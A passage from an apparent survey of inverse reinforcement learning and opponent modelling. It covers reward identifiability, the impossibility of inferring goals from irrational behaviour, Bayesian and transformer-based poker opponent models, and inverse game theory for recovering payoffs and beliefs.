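The agent now gets an extra Φ(s) for being in state s, but the same amount, discounted, is subtracted from her reward for the step that took her there. Kang shows that this adds Φ(s) to the value of every action in state s, so the differences between actions, and therefore the policy, stay the same. In the café example, Φ is −10 at the café and zero elsewhere, which subtracts 10 from the reward for the visit and adds 9 to the reward for the turn.

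Cao and colleagues prove that all the rewards that fit a policy are related in this way if the agent is noisily rational and the observer knows its beliefs and noise level. With n states and k actions, the observer has nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) numbers. The remaining n are the values of the states, which the observer can set freely. Rawat and Rust mention an extreme case in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This fits any policy perfectly, but it describes an agent that takes every action for its own sake and never needs to look ahead.

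The differences between these rewards matter only when the world changes, because until then they all predict the same behaviour. If the café moves to the right-hand road, a woman who wants coffee will turn right, but a woman who likes turning left will still turn left. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its reward from city traffic. If the learned reward mixes what drivers want with how city traffic responds, the car may drive well in the city and fail on country roads.

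Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine showed something similar in 2018 with a simulated four-legged ant, disabling two of its legs after training. An ant trained with a method that ties the reward to the original body failed completely, but one trained with a method designed to remove the shaping term learned to crawl. Kang points out that this second method is certain to find the true reward only under strong conditions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that actions have no random effects.

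### What restores identification

Economists commonly assume rational expectations, meaning the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those beliefs by counting how often each action led to each outcome. This assumption removes the trade-off between belief and reward, but not the ambiguity from reward shaping.

The observer can also remove the shaping by using rewards he already knows. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that he needs only the reward of one action in each state, together with the agent's beliefs and discount factor. In Kang's version of the proof, the observer first uses the ratio of two actions' frequencies to find the difference between their values. The only unknowns in the value equation for the action with the known reward are then the values of the states, and the equation has exactly one solution. He can then find the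 reward of every other action by subtracting the expected future value from that action's value. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction that assumed the reward for giving up on a story was zero.

Kang calls this assumption a normalization, not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair. The assumption does not worsen the fit, because some reward with the chosen value will match any policy. But if the chosen value is wrong, predictions for a changed world can be wrong too. An observer who assumed that visiting the café was worth nothing would conclude that the woman likes turning left, and would have no evidence of his mistake until the café moved.

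Watching the agent in a second environment can replace the known reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward function but face different transition probabilities, or discount the future differently, their two policies together can fix the reward up to an added constant. The environments have to differ enough that any shaping other than a constant one would change behaviour in at least one of them. The woman's behaviour after the café moves rules out the love of left turns, but she might still value the café at 15, the park at 5 and walking down either road at −4.5. Those values fit both sets of mornings, and to rule them out the observer would need something like a morning when one of the roads leads straight home.

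*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for identifying the reward from behaviour in two and three environments. It also shows that when two experts face the same environment and differ only in how much they discount the future, their policies determine the reward in exactly those environments where a single expert's policy would determine a reward that depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same from day to day and the observer knows what the final state is worth, changes in behaviour as a deadline approaches can reveal the rest of the reward.

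An experimenter can also choose the environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh consider an experimenter who rearranges a maze to learn what the agent inside it wants. They distinguish the ambiguity that such experiments can reduce from two kinds that remain in every environment. The first is that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything a perfectly rational agent does. The second is that multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best.

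### When beliefs are false or change

All these results require the observer to know what the agent believes. The assumption of rational expectations fails if her beliefs are false, and knowing the reward of one action helps only partly. Suppose the observer knows that a fold is worth nothing to Alice, and sees her call 73% of the time. At the noise level in the earlier example, that makes a call worth 20 chips to her. She may have no feelings about calling and believe she has a 35% chance of winning. If players with her cards really win 60% of such hands, an observer who assumes rational expectations will think she expects 70 chips from a call, and will conclude that she dislikes calling enough to offset 50 of them. He is right about the total value she places on a call, but he mistakes her pessimism for a dislike of calling.

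The two-environment result fails in a similar way, because it assumes that the woman knows how each environment works. If nobody tells her that the café has moved, she will turn left as usual, and the observer will think he has proof that she likes turning left. When she finds out and starts turning right, he will think her tastes have changed.

Extra environments also help little if the player's beliefs may be wrong in each of them. She might always be 20 percentage points less confident of winning than the observer supposes, but also get enjoyment from calling that is worth 40 chips to her. Each point of confidence is worth two chips, so the two differences cancel. Her choices can reveal them only in hands where the observer thinks she puts her chance of winning below 20%, because her actual estimate can't be negative. A smaller gap in confidence, offset by less enjoyment of calling, would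 be even harder to detect.

Rawat and Rust note that "model-free" methods, which never model beliefs, don't avoid the problem. These methods use the transitions in the log directly, so they implicitly assume that the agent expected what tended to happen. Conversely, an observer who knows the reward can solve for the beliefs, as economists have done with tennis players' serves.

Predictions can still be accurate when the assumptions behind them are wrong or unproven. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about a changed world are the same under every reward that fits the observed behaviour. They also cite a study in which a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. This kind of test is stronger evidence for a model than a good fit to the original log, because rewards that fit the log equally well could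 have failed it.

### If the agent may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses well by her own standards, apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy, including any mistakes the person makes. The observer knows the policy and wants to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

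Their first theorem is that, for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can produce the observed policy whatever the reward is. They then give three planner-reward pairs that fit any person's behaviour.

| Reward | Planner | The person it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Produces the observed policy whatever the reward | Wants nothing and acts as she does anyway |
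| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Wants to do exactly what she does, and never errs |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Hates everything she does, and always errs |

A machine would find no way to help her if it accepted the first description, and no room for improvement if it accepted the second.

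The possible damage is large. A policy's regret is how much less it earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) on machines that receive corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy a machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Suppose the machine must choose between two buttons, one worth +1 to the person and the other −1, and has no information about which is which. The greatest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected regret to 1, and no other rule guarantees less.

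Results of this kind are common in machine learning, where researchers usually get around them by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Given the simplest pair that fits the policy, a few more lines of code will run the planner on the reward to get the policy, and a few more will turn that policy into any of the three pairs in the table. So none of the three can be much more complex than the simplest pair.

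They argue that a sensible account of a person is longer than the absurd ones. It has to include her biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to specify what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. This part of the argument is, by their own account, a conjecture. But if it is wrong, the sensible account is only as simple as the absurd ones, and simplicity still gives the observer little reason to choose it.

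They also have a result that doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both halves of the sensible account gives a person who wants the opposite of everything and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever she wants. The behaviour is the same, and the program is only two minus signs longer. A machine that ranked explanations by simplicity would therefore rank a person's real goals barely above their exact opposites.

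### Whether better assumptions would help

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of a person is the single character 0 and every alternative is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and they also accept that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. Their theorem covers languages in which a few basic operations are short, such as running a planner on a reward or negating both. It does not cover the rigged language, but a designer would already have to know the sensible account to create that language.

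Other critics suggested different measures of simplicity. One is running time, which seems to count against the second pair in the table because its planner has to work out the person's policy again for every action it compares. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a slightly longer planner could recognise rewards of this form and skip the repetition. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or the reward alone, doesn't help either, since each absurd pair has at least one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex also fails, because one can meet that requirement by using the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest.

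A more promising response is to give the machine a richer prior over planners, for example that people are roughly competent and err in the ways psychologists have documented. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend looking for something like this, between full noisy rationality and a bare preference for simplicity. It would exclude the absurd pairs, but only because of what the machine assumed at the start. If two pairs produce the same policy, they give every observation the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay at their prior value. No amount of behavioural data can then correct a mistaken assumption about which pair is right, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative.

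Knowing the planner for certain might not be enough either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents who discount a reward t steps away by a factor such as 1/(1 + t), which fits human behaviour better than the usual βᵗ. In its example, joining a gym gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and the benefit one step after exercising is 30. From home, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

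Suppose an observer knows exactly how an agent with inconsistent discounting discounts and plans, and wants to recommend what she would do if she discounted consistently. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment, and for nearly every consistent discount rate, some other reward explains her behaviour equally well but leads to a different recommendation. This ambiguity matters even if the environment stays the same, whereas reward shaping does no harm for an agent who already discounts consistently until the environment changes.

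A machine with a complete record of behaviour could copy the policy without splitting it, but it needs the split to improve on the policy. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, examines the plan of observing a user, inferring her preferences and then using them to improve the world. The "easy" version of the problem assumes the machine has unlimited computing power and data on human behaviour. Christiano thinks it is still hard because the machine has to find a better policy than the one it is learning from. A copy of Alice would play poker as well as she does, and repeat her errors. To play better on her behalf, the machine has to know which of her folds were errors, and that depends on the split.

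### Hidden beliefs without irrationality

Alice's hidden belief need not make her irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann include false beliefs among the human limitations that a planner has to cover, but when they use a version of her poker hand in an appendix, they assume that she is rational given her estimate of Bob's cards. Whether Alice wants money or Bob, she is making no mistake by her own standards, so an observer who knew for certain that she had no biases would be just as unsure what she wants.

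A complete record of behaviour can help an observer separate Alice's beliefs from her values, but only if he limits the ways she might be irrational. The record includes what she would do if she glimpsed Bob's cards. Suppose the observer assumes that she is rational, believes what she sees and cares only about how the hand ends. If she calls when she sees that she is winning, he can infer that she wants money. He can then infer from each call she made without seeing the cards that she thought her chances were good. But if she may be irrational in any way at all, he can't infer anything about her aim from what she does after the glimpse.

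## How poker programs model and exploit opponents without knowing their motives

Working out what someone wants requires assumptions, even with a complete record of her behaviour. Poker programs have much less complete records, because players who fold don't show their cards, but they can still learn to win a lot of money from weak opponents. They do this by estimating only the opponent's strategy, which is how often he takes each action with each hand. Researchers call this estimate an opponent model. The program can then compute the best response, which is the strategy that earns the most against that model.

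### Learning from hands that end in a fold

If players always showed their cards, a poker program could model them mostly by counting how often they took each action with each card in each situation. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) point out in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that a fold hides the card, so there is no way to tell which count to increase.

Researchers often study the problem in Kuhn poker, a tiny game that Harold Kuhn described in 1950. The deck has a King, a Queen and a Jack. Two players each put $1 in the pot and get one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player can bet $1 or check, which means passing without betting. If the first player checks, the second can also check or bet $1. Whenever one player bets, the other must call or fold. If nobody folds, both show their cards and the higher card wins.

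Suppose a program bets with the King, and its opponent is equally likely to have the Queen or the Jack. Over many such hands, the opponent calls and shows the Queen in 10% of them and folds in the other 90%. He has the Queen in 50% of the hands, so he folds it in 40%, which is 80% of the times he has it. He never calls with the Jack, so he always folds it. The program has worked out how he responds to a bet with either card without seeing any card he folded.

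The subtraction works because the program knows how often the opponent gets each card and sees his card whenever he calls. Kuhn poker is unusually convenient because the second player can always force a showdown, either by calling a bet or by checking after a check. A program that acts first can therefore work out his whole strategy if it keeps betting and checking with enough different cards. If it bets only with Kings, it never learns what he does with a King when he faces a bet.

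Now change the rules so that the second player can also raise, by matching the $1 bet and adding another $1. The program has the Queen and bets, and its opponent has the King or the Jack. He never calls. He folds half the time and raises half the time, and the program folds to every raise, so nobody ever shows a card. Many strategies fit this record, including these three:

| Raises with a King | Raises with a Jack | What the program would gain on average by calling a raise |
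|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | −$1 |
| Half the time | Half the time | +$2 |
| Never | Always | +$5 |

When the program faces a raise, the pot holds $5 and a call costs $1. Folding is right against the first opponent and a bad mistake against the other two, but a million more hands of the same kind would not show which one the program is playing. If it starts with the same prior for Kings and Jacks, Bayes' rule will keep its average estimate at 50% for each card, because nothing in the record distinguishes the two cards. It can find out which opponent it faces by calling some raises and looking at the cards.

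### Bayesian opponent models

Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper they first presented in 2005, developed a general method for learning from both kinds of hand. The program gives every possible opponent strategy a prior probability and updates it after each hand. After a showdown, it multiplies a strategy's probability by the chance that an opponent using that strategy would have acted as he did with the cards he showed. After a fold, it calculates that chance for every hand he could have held and adds the results. In symbols, where × also joins the terms for separate hands,

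P(strategy | hands) ∝ P(strategy) × [showdowns: P(actions | cards shown)] × [folds: Σ P(actions | possible cards)].

The chances of the deal and of the program's own actions drop out, since they are the same for every opponent strategy.

In the example with the King, let q be the chance that the opponent calls with a Queen and j the chance that he calls with a Jack. After 100 hands with ten shown Queens and 90 folds, the probability of the record is proportional to

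q¹⁰ × [(1 − q)/2 + (1 − j)/2]⁹⁰.

This is highest when q is 20% and j is zero, which agrees with the subtraction. The formula also measures how badly other strategies fit. An opponent who called with 40% of his Queens and no Jacks would be about 40 times less likely to produce this record.

The method assumes that the opponent never changes his strategy, which Southey and colleagues admit is unrealistic. It also depends heavily on the prior in a large game. Even with fixed bet sizes, two-player Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁸ states, so a program will almost never see the same information set twice. It has to use what the opponent did in one situation to predict what he will do in another. The team relied on an expert for this, who described a player's style, rather than his preferences, with five numbers: how strong a hand he needs to start the betting, how strong a hand he needs to raise someone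 else's bet, how often he bluffs, how often he folds, and how often he disguises a strong hand by playing it slowly.

A program also needs to learn quickly, because a game against a person lasts a few hundred hands at most, as Hoehn, Southey and colleagues note in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*. The tests in *Bayes' Bluff* therefore used matches of 200 hands. Some were in Leduc hold'em, a game the team invented with six cards and two rounds of betting. Two of the three Bayesian versions reached a steady rate of winning within ten hands against opponents drawn at random from their own prior, the easiest case for a Bayesian program. In Texas hold'em, the Bayesian program did only slightly better than Vexbot, an earlier program that counted frequencies and had no prior.

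In the Leduc matches, a few unlucky showdowns could lead Vexbot to model its opponent as someone who always had a winning hand. It would then fold in most similar hands, and since folding ended the hand without a showdown, it never saw the cards that would have corrected the model. This is the trap from the raising example, except that here the program's own bad inference caused it.

### How a sampled model can settle on the wrong strategy

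When a program is unsure of its opponent's strategy, its best choice on average is the Bayesian Best Response, which earns the most when each possible opponent strategy is weighted by its probability. Ganzfried and Sun prove that the program's expected payoff against the whole range of strategies equals its payoff against their average, so it only needs to find the average strategy and respond to that.

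That average is hard to calculate, however, because there are infinitely many strategies. Southey and colleagues approximated it by drawing 1,000 strategies from the prior before the match and updating only their probabilities. In the Leduc tests, one of the 1,000 held nearly all the probability after fewer than 20 hands, although it was very unlikely to match the opponent's strategy exactly.

Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling of Static Opponents in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows that playing longer may not fix this. One of his examples uses rock-paper-scissors, where nothing is hidden after the throw. The opponent plays each option a third of the time, and the program has sampled three strategies:

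| Sampled strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Chance of producing rock, paper, scissors in that order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 3.2% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.8% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3.0% |

The plain average of the three is exactly the opponent's strategy, so giving each a weight of one third would represent him perfectly. But Bayes' rule weights A, B and C by how well each alone explains all of the opponent's throws, and A fits slightly better than the others. After 300 throws split evenly among the three options, A is more than 600 times as likely as C. The program ends up giving A almost all the weight, and its best response is to play scissors every time. It predicts a net gain of 0.2 per throw but actually breaks even. If the opponent noticed, he could play rock and win every throw.

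Ganzfried drops the samples and has the program search all strategies for the most probable one. Such searches often get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. He avoids this by describing the opponent's strategy with the probabilities of whole sequences of actions. A showdown then adds the logarithm of one such probability to the total score, and a fold adds the logarithm of a weighted sum of several. With a suitable prior, the total is a concave function, so any local peak is also the highest point, and the program can reach it from any starting point by moving uphill.

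His prior has the same effect as adding one call and one fold with each card to the data. After the 100 hands with the King, the method would estimate that the opponent calls with 21% of his Queens and 2% of his Jacks. With more hands of the same kind, the estimates would approach 20% and 0%.

In the first version of the paper, Ganzfried claimed without conditions that the model would approach the opponent's true strategy. The revised version requires that the prior allow for the true strategy, that different strategies lead to different observable play, and that every situation in which the opponent has to choose keep coming up. The third condition isn't enough without the second. In the raising example, the opponent keeps getting both Kings and Jacks and keeps having to choose, but the program can't tell his possible strategies apart because it always folds. The program therefore has to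 keep playing in a way that helps it distinguish them, and a best response to its current model won't necessarily do that.

Ganzfried tested the method in Kuhn poker on 100 opponents drawn from the prior, with 3,000 hands against each. The sampling programs had ten sampled strategies each. By the last hand, the average winnings per hand were as follows:

| How the program plays | Winnings per hand |
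|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | $0.576 |
| Ganzfried's method | $0.573 |
| Bayesian Best Response with ten samples | $0.557 |
| Best response to a sample drawn at random by its probability | $0.547 |
| Best response to the most probable sample | $0.537 |
| The equilibrium strategy that does best against this opponent | $0.173 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit anyone, and the program that used one won less than a third as much as the others. The new method won very close to the maximum, but the sampled Bayesian Best Response still won 97% of the maximum with a model that Ganzfried had shown could be permanently wrong.

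A wrong model can be good enough because a best response often depends on only a rough estimate. Suppose the program has a Jack and is deciding whether to bluff. If it checks, it will lose its $1 ante. Compared with checking, a bet gains $2 if the opponent folds and loses another $1 if he calls, so the bluff pays if he folds more than a third of the time. He has a King or a Queen equally often and always calls with the King, so the bluff pays only if he folds more than two thirds of his Queens. The opponent in the earlier example folds 80% of them, so the bluff is worth 20 cents on average. A program that estimated 70% or 95% would also bluff.

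### The danger of a full best response

The same bluff shows how a best response can backfire. If the opponent realises that the program always bets its Jacks and starts calling with every Queen, the bluff loses a dollar each time instead of gaining 20 cents. He may have planned this, folding too often at first to encourage the program to bluff. Ganzfried and Sun list such deception among the reasons a model can be wrong, along with opponents who improve, unlucky samples and a bad prior. They also prove that small errors in the model cost only a little, which is reassuring about an unlucky sample but not about an opponent who changes his strategy completely.

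An equilibrium strategy removes the danger because, in a two-player game where one player wins whatever the other loses, it guarantees at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does. This result is called the value of the game, and for the first player in Kuhn poker it is a loss of about 6 cents a hand. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average result falls below that value against the best possible opponent. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, while a best response to a model of the opponent can be highly exploitable.

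*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The program prepares for an opponent who follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the program most. The result ranges from an equilibrium strategy when p is zero to a full best response when p is one. Ganzfried and Sun report that values of p such as 0.95 or 0.99 can exploit an opponent nearly as well as a full best response, with much less risk. They still find it too cautious to prepare for an opponent who might play perfectly against the program, and would rather prepare for one who plays slightly differently from the model.

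The trade-off between exploiting an opponent and becoming exploitable depends on the opponent. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, computed a version of the restricted response for several Leduc opponents whose strategies they knew exactly. Against an opponent who called far too often, setting p to 0.5 captured 46% of the gain from a full best response, with 6% of its exploitability. Against an opponent who played almost perfectly, the full best response was the most exploitable strategy they plotted, even though there was little to win.

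### Systems from 2026

Recent programs can learn to recognise opponents without anyone writing out a prior over strategies. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) builds on AlphaHoldem, a 2022 program that learned strong play mainly from games against its past versions but does not use information from earlier hands. AlphaExploitem adds a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to process the history of the match. One part condenses each past hand into a list of numbers, and another combines these lists into a description of the match so far. The history includes the actions and the cards that players showed, but not how much each player won, because the program can infer that.

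AlphaExploitem trained against strong versions of itself, a wider range of its past versions, and a set of deliberately flawed players. In Kuhn poker, the flawed players included a "maniac" who bets every King and Jack, a "nit" who bets or calls only with a King, and a "folder" who never bets or calls.

In Leduc hold'em, AlphaExploitem won about 1.10 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) a hand from the flawed players it had trained against and 1.16 from new ones. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the match history from the program, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52. About half of its winnings therefore came from observing the particular opponent, and the rest from a style that beats weak players in general. In Kuhn poker, hiding the history cut its winnings from 0.38 to 0.09 against the familiar players and from 0.10 to 0.03 against the new ones.

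The program also nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy. But almost all of the flawed players in the tests had fixed strategies. The exception switched between maniac and folder every 50 hands. None of the flawed players tried to trick the program.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) describes another transformer, trained in two stages. It first learns to identify an opponent's habits while playing an equilibrium strategy, then gradually shifts towards exploiting them. Against 12 Leduc opponents (six styles, each at two strengths), it won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play, and 0.821 more against the weakest.

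Li and Huang designed their program for opponents who might be setting a trap, using a method they call confidence-scheduled restricted responses. The program begins with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in 12 broad types of situation. It gives each frequency a confidence interval that stays valid however often the program checks it. It treats the opponent as having a weakness only if the whole interval lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Even then, it models the weakness cautiously, using the end of the interval closest to equilibrium.

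Next, the program computes restricted responses to this model for several values of p. Before playing any of them, it calculates exactly how much more each one would lose on average against the best possible opponent than equilibrium play would. It rejects any strategy that exceeds a set limit, which was 0.15 chips a hand in the main Leduc test. The check doesn't use the opponent model, so a bad model can reduce the program's winnings but can't push its worst-case average loss over the limit.

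In that test, with 24 opponents and 800 hands a match, the program ended up winning 0.209 chips a hand more than equilibrium play, about six times the gain of a rival program that switched to a full best response only after finding firm evidence of profit. A simpler program that played a full best response half the time gained slightly more, 0.227 chips a hand. But at its most exploitable, it could have lost 2.04 chips a hand to a perfect opponent.

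Li and Huang also wrote opponents designed to punish the program. One played badly until the program began to exploit it, then switched to the best reply. The program lost less than 0.01 chips a hand on average, while the same program without a budget lost 1.25. Across three games, the program's losses stayed within the calculated limits in all 36,000 hands they checked, apart from tiny numerical errors.

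This safety makes the program exploit its opponents slowly and incompletely. A best response to the opponents' true strategies would have won 1.169 chips a hand in the main test, more than five times what the program won. The program had particular trouble with players who made small mistakes in many situations rather than a big mistake in one. It found something to exploit in only one of 12 such opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it also won nothing from three players with weaknesses worth at least 1.30 chips a hand, because the situations where they went wrong came up too rarely for it to be sure.

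### Predicting a player and knowing what the player wants

None of these programs estimates what its opponent wants. Ganzfried notes that his modelling method doesn't use the game's payoffs, which matter only when the program computes its best response. For that, the program needs only its own payoffs, which are given in the rules. Playing safely doesn't require knowing the opponent's motive either, because an equilibrium strategy's guarantee holds no matter how the opponent plays or why.

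The folder in the AlphaExploitem tests is an extreme example because it folds even a King, which can't lose in Kuhn poker. A person who played like this might be losing on purpose, might have misunderstood the rules, or might have lost their internet connection on a site that folds for absent players. In each case, an opposing program should bet at every opportunity, and it will win $1 a hand.

Guesses about motives can still speed up learning. Ganzfried mentions priors centred on an equilibrium strategy, which amount to assuming that the opponent wants chips and plays well. A program with such a prior would at first mispredict an opponent who was losing on purpose, but informative hands would correct its model because his strategy affects the play it observes. If two motives lead to the same strategy, no number of hands at the same stakes will correct a wrong guess about which one he has.

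Suppose the program plays Kuhn poker against Carol and Dave, who have the same strategy. When they face a bet, both call with every King, fold every Jack and fold 80% of their Queens. Carol wants to win money, but when she folds a Queen she thinks there is only a 15% chance that the program is bluffing with a Jack. A call costs her $1 to win $3, so she would need a 25% chance to break even. Dave owes the program's owner a favour and wants to lose money to him without anyone noticing. He correctly thinks that half the bets he faces with a Queen are bluffs, and he folds because a call would make money on average. Nobody sees the Queens he folds, and he avoids suspicion by playing his Kings and Jacks normally and calling with a few Queens.

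If Dave were less careful, he would fold his Kings and call with his Jacks. An observer who assumed that he understood the game could then infer that he wanted to lose, because no belief about the other player's card would justify either choice for someone trying to win. But Dave has made his play look exactly like Carol's, so the program builds the same model of both and wins the same amount from each by bluffing with its Jacks.

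Now suppose the ante rises from $1 to $5 while the bet stays at $1. A call costs $1 to win $11, so Carol needs only a one in twelve chance of winning. If her beliefs haven't changed, she will start calling with all her Queens. Dave will keep folding his as often as before, since each fold now gives away more money. The program's model, learned at the old stakes, predicts that both will fold 80% of their Queens. That is still correct for Dave, and each bluff against him is now worth $3.40 on average, but Carol now calls every time, so each bluff against her loses an extra dollar.

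The program could learn Carol's new strategy from more hands. But to predict the change, it would need to estimate what she wanted and what she believed, as some other algorithms try to do.

The difference matters even at the original stakes if the program is playing on behalf of Carol or Dave. Half the bets they face with a Queen are bluffs, so calling instead of folding gains $1 on average. Calling with every Queen would correct an expensive mistake for Carol, but for Dave it would win back money he was trying to give away.

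## Algorithms that infer what players want or believe from their play

Researchers use inverse game theory to explain a strategy like Carol's. It starts from the players' behaviour and looks for payoffs that would make that behaviour an equilibrium, whereas ordinary game theory starts from the payoffs and works out how the players would behave in equilibrium.

This approach assumes that each player knows the other's strategy, because a player in equilibrium responds to the way the other player really plays. Carol doesn't know her opponent's strategy; she greatly underestimates how often her opponent bluffs. She folds Queens when calling would make money, so an algorithm that assumed she knew the true bluffing rate would wrongly infer that she wants something besides money. It would infer the same about Dave, who plays identically and does want something besides money.

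### Why many payoffs fit

Even if both players know each other's strategies, their play doesn't determine their payoffs. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that a payoff table full of zeros fits any equilibrium, because players who get zero from every outcome can't gain by changing strategy.

Many researchers exclude the zeros by assuming a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It applies noisy rationality to every player at once, so each judges an action by its average payoff against the other player's equally noisy strategy. If u(a) is that average payoff, P(a) is how often the player chooses action a, and α is the sensitivity to payoffs, then

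u(a) − u(b) = (1/α) · log[P(a)/P(b)].

We can now infer how much better one action is than another from how often the player chooses each. If α is 1, a player who chooses a three times as often as b values a about 1.1 more than b. If every payoff were zero, the players would choose completely at random, so all-zero payoffs fit the data only if the players choose that way.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to zero-sum games, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. If the players have m and n actions, their behaviour gives m + n − 2 linear equations. The payoff table has m × n entries, so two players with ten actions each give 18 equations for 100 unknowns. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that a smaller set of unknown numbers generates the whole table. They prove that the answer is unique exactly when the equations contain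 as many independent constraints as there are numbers in this smaller set. Otherwise, the algorithm returns a set of possible payoffs instead of a single estimate.

Rock-paper-scissors fails this test even when the stakes are the only unknown. Players in equilibrium choose each option a third of the time whether they are playing for $1 or $100, so an algorithm can't infer the stakes from their choices.

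In other games the stakes do affect behaviour, but so does α, which the observer may not know. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, point out that a careful player in a low-stakes game behaves exactly like an erratic player in a high-stakes one. They separate the stakes from α by assuming the overall size of the rewards is known. If the assumed size is wrong by some factor, the estimated noise is wrong by the same factor, but the estimated relative importance of the rewards is still correct.

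### Recovering a belief about the deck

An observer who already knows the payoffs can use the same equations to infer a belief. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, built an early system for doing this. It starts with a guess at the unknown numbers in a game and solves for the quantal response equilibrium. It then compares that equilibrium with the observed actions, calculates which small changes to the numbers would improve the match, and adjusts its guess. It repeats these steps until the match stops improving.

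Ling and colleagues stated that the system could not recover an arbitrary payoff table, because there are on the order of nm unknown payoffs and only n + m constraints. So they built most of each game's structure into the system, set α to 1, and had it learn only a few numbers.

In one test, the system learned the payoffs in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the payoffs varied from round to round with two features the system could observe. When the training data grew from 2,000 to 5,000 examples, its predictions of the players' strategies improved markedly, but its estimates of the payoffs did not. Better predictions therefore did not show that the estimates were closer to the true payoffs.

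Another test used a simple poker game with four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player antes 10 and gets one card, and the betting is much like that in Kuhn poker, with bets of 10. Both players show their cards at the end of every hand, even after a fold, so the observer always knows which card went with which action. The deck is stacked so that some cards turn up more often than others, and the system has to work out from the betting how it is stacked.

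A player's bets depend on the deck because the deck determines what the other player is likely to hold. Suppose she has the 3 and faces a bet. If all four cards are equally likely to be dealt, the other player has the 4 a third of the time. If the 4 has a 10% chance of being dealt first and each of the other cards has a 30% chance, he has it only 14% of the time (0.1 out of the remaining 0.7), so she has more reason to call.

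Ling and colleagues ran three experiments, each with its own randomly chosen weights. In each experiment they trained the system five times on different sets of simulated hands, with 2,500 passes through the data. They report that the estimates improved with more data, but they plot the errors without giving the numbers.

An observer who sees every card could learn how the deck is stacked just by counting. Ling and colleagues note this and suggest that their method is useful for learning what the players *believe* about the deck, which may be wrong. Their experiments don't test that case, because the simulated players knew the true weights. The method also gives both players the same belief, so it can't represent a game in which only one of them has noticed that the deck is stacked.

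The system can recover the weights because it already knows the payoffs. It assumes that players care only about chips and value a given pot the same whichever cards they hold. Each entry in its payoff table is the probability of a deal multiplied by the chips that change hands, and the equilibrium depends only on these products. A 5% chance of a deal that loses 20 chips contributes −1 to a player's average, and so does a 10% chance of a deal that loses 10.

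If the system could set both factors freely, it could double the believed probability of a deal, halve how much winning or losing it matters to the two players, and predict exactly the same play. Mr. Smith's beliefs and values offset each other in his bets in the same way.

### When the players are real firms

Economists who study competition often have to estimate both payoffs and beliefs. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a method that can recover both from firms' decisions. The method requires a variable that affects a firm's profit only through what its rival does, such as the rival's costs. It also requires separate estimates of the firm's beliefs at two values of that variable. Researchers using this method found that Burger King's beliefs were biased. If they had assumed its beliefs were accurate, they would have substantially underestimated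 the effect of competition.

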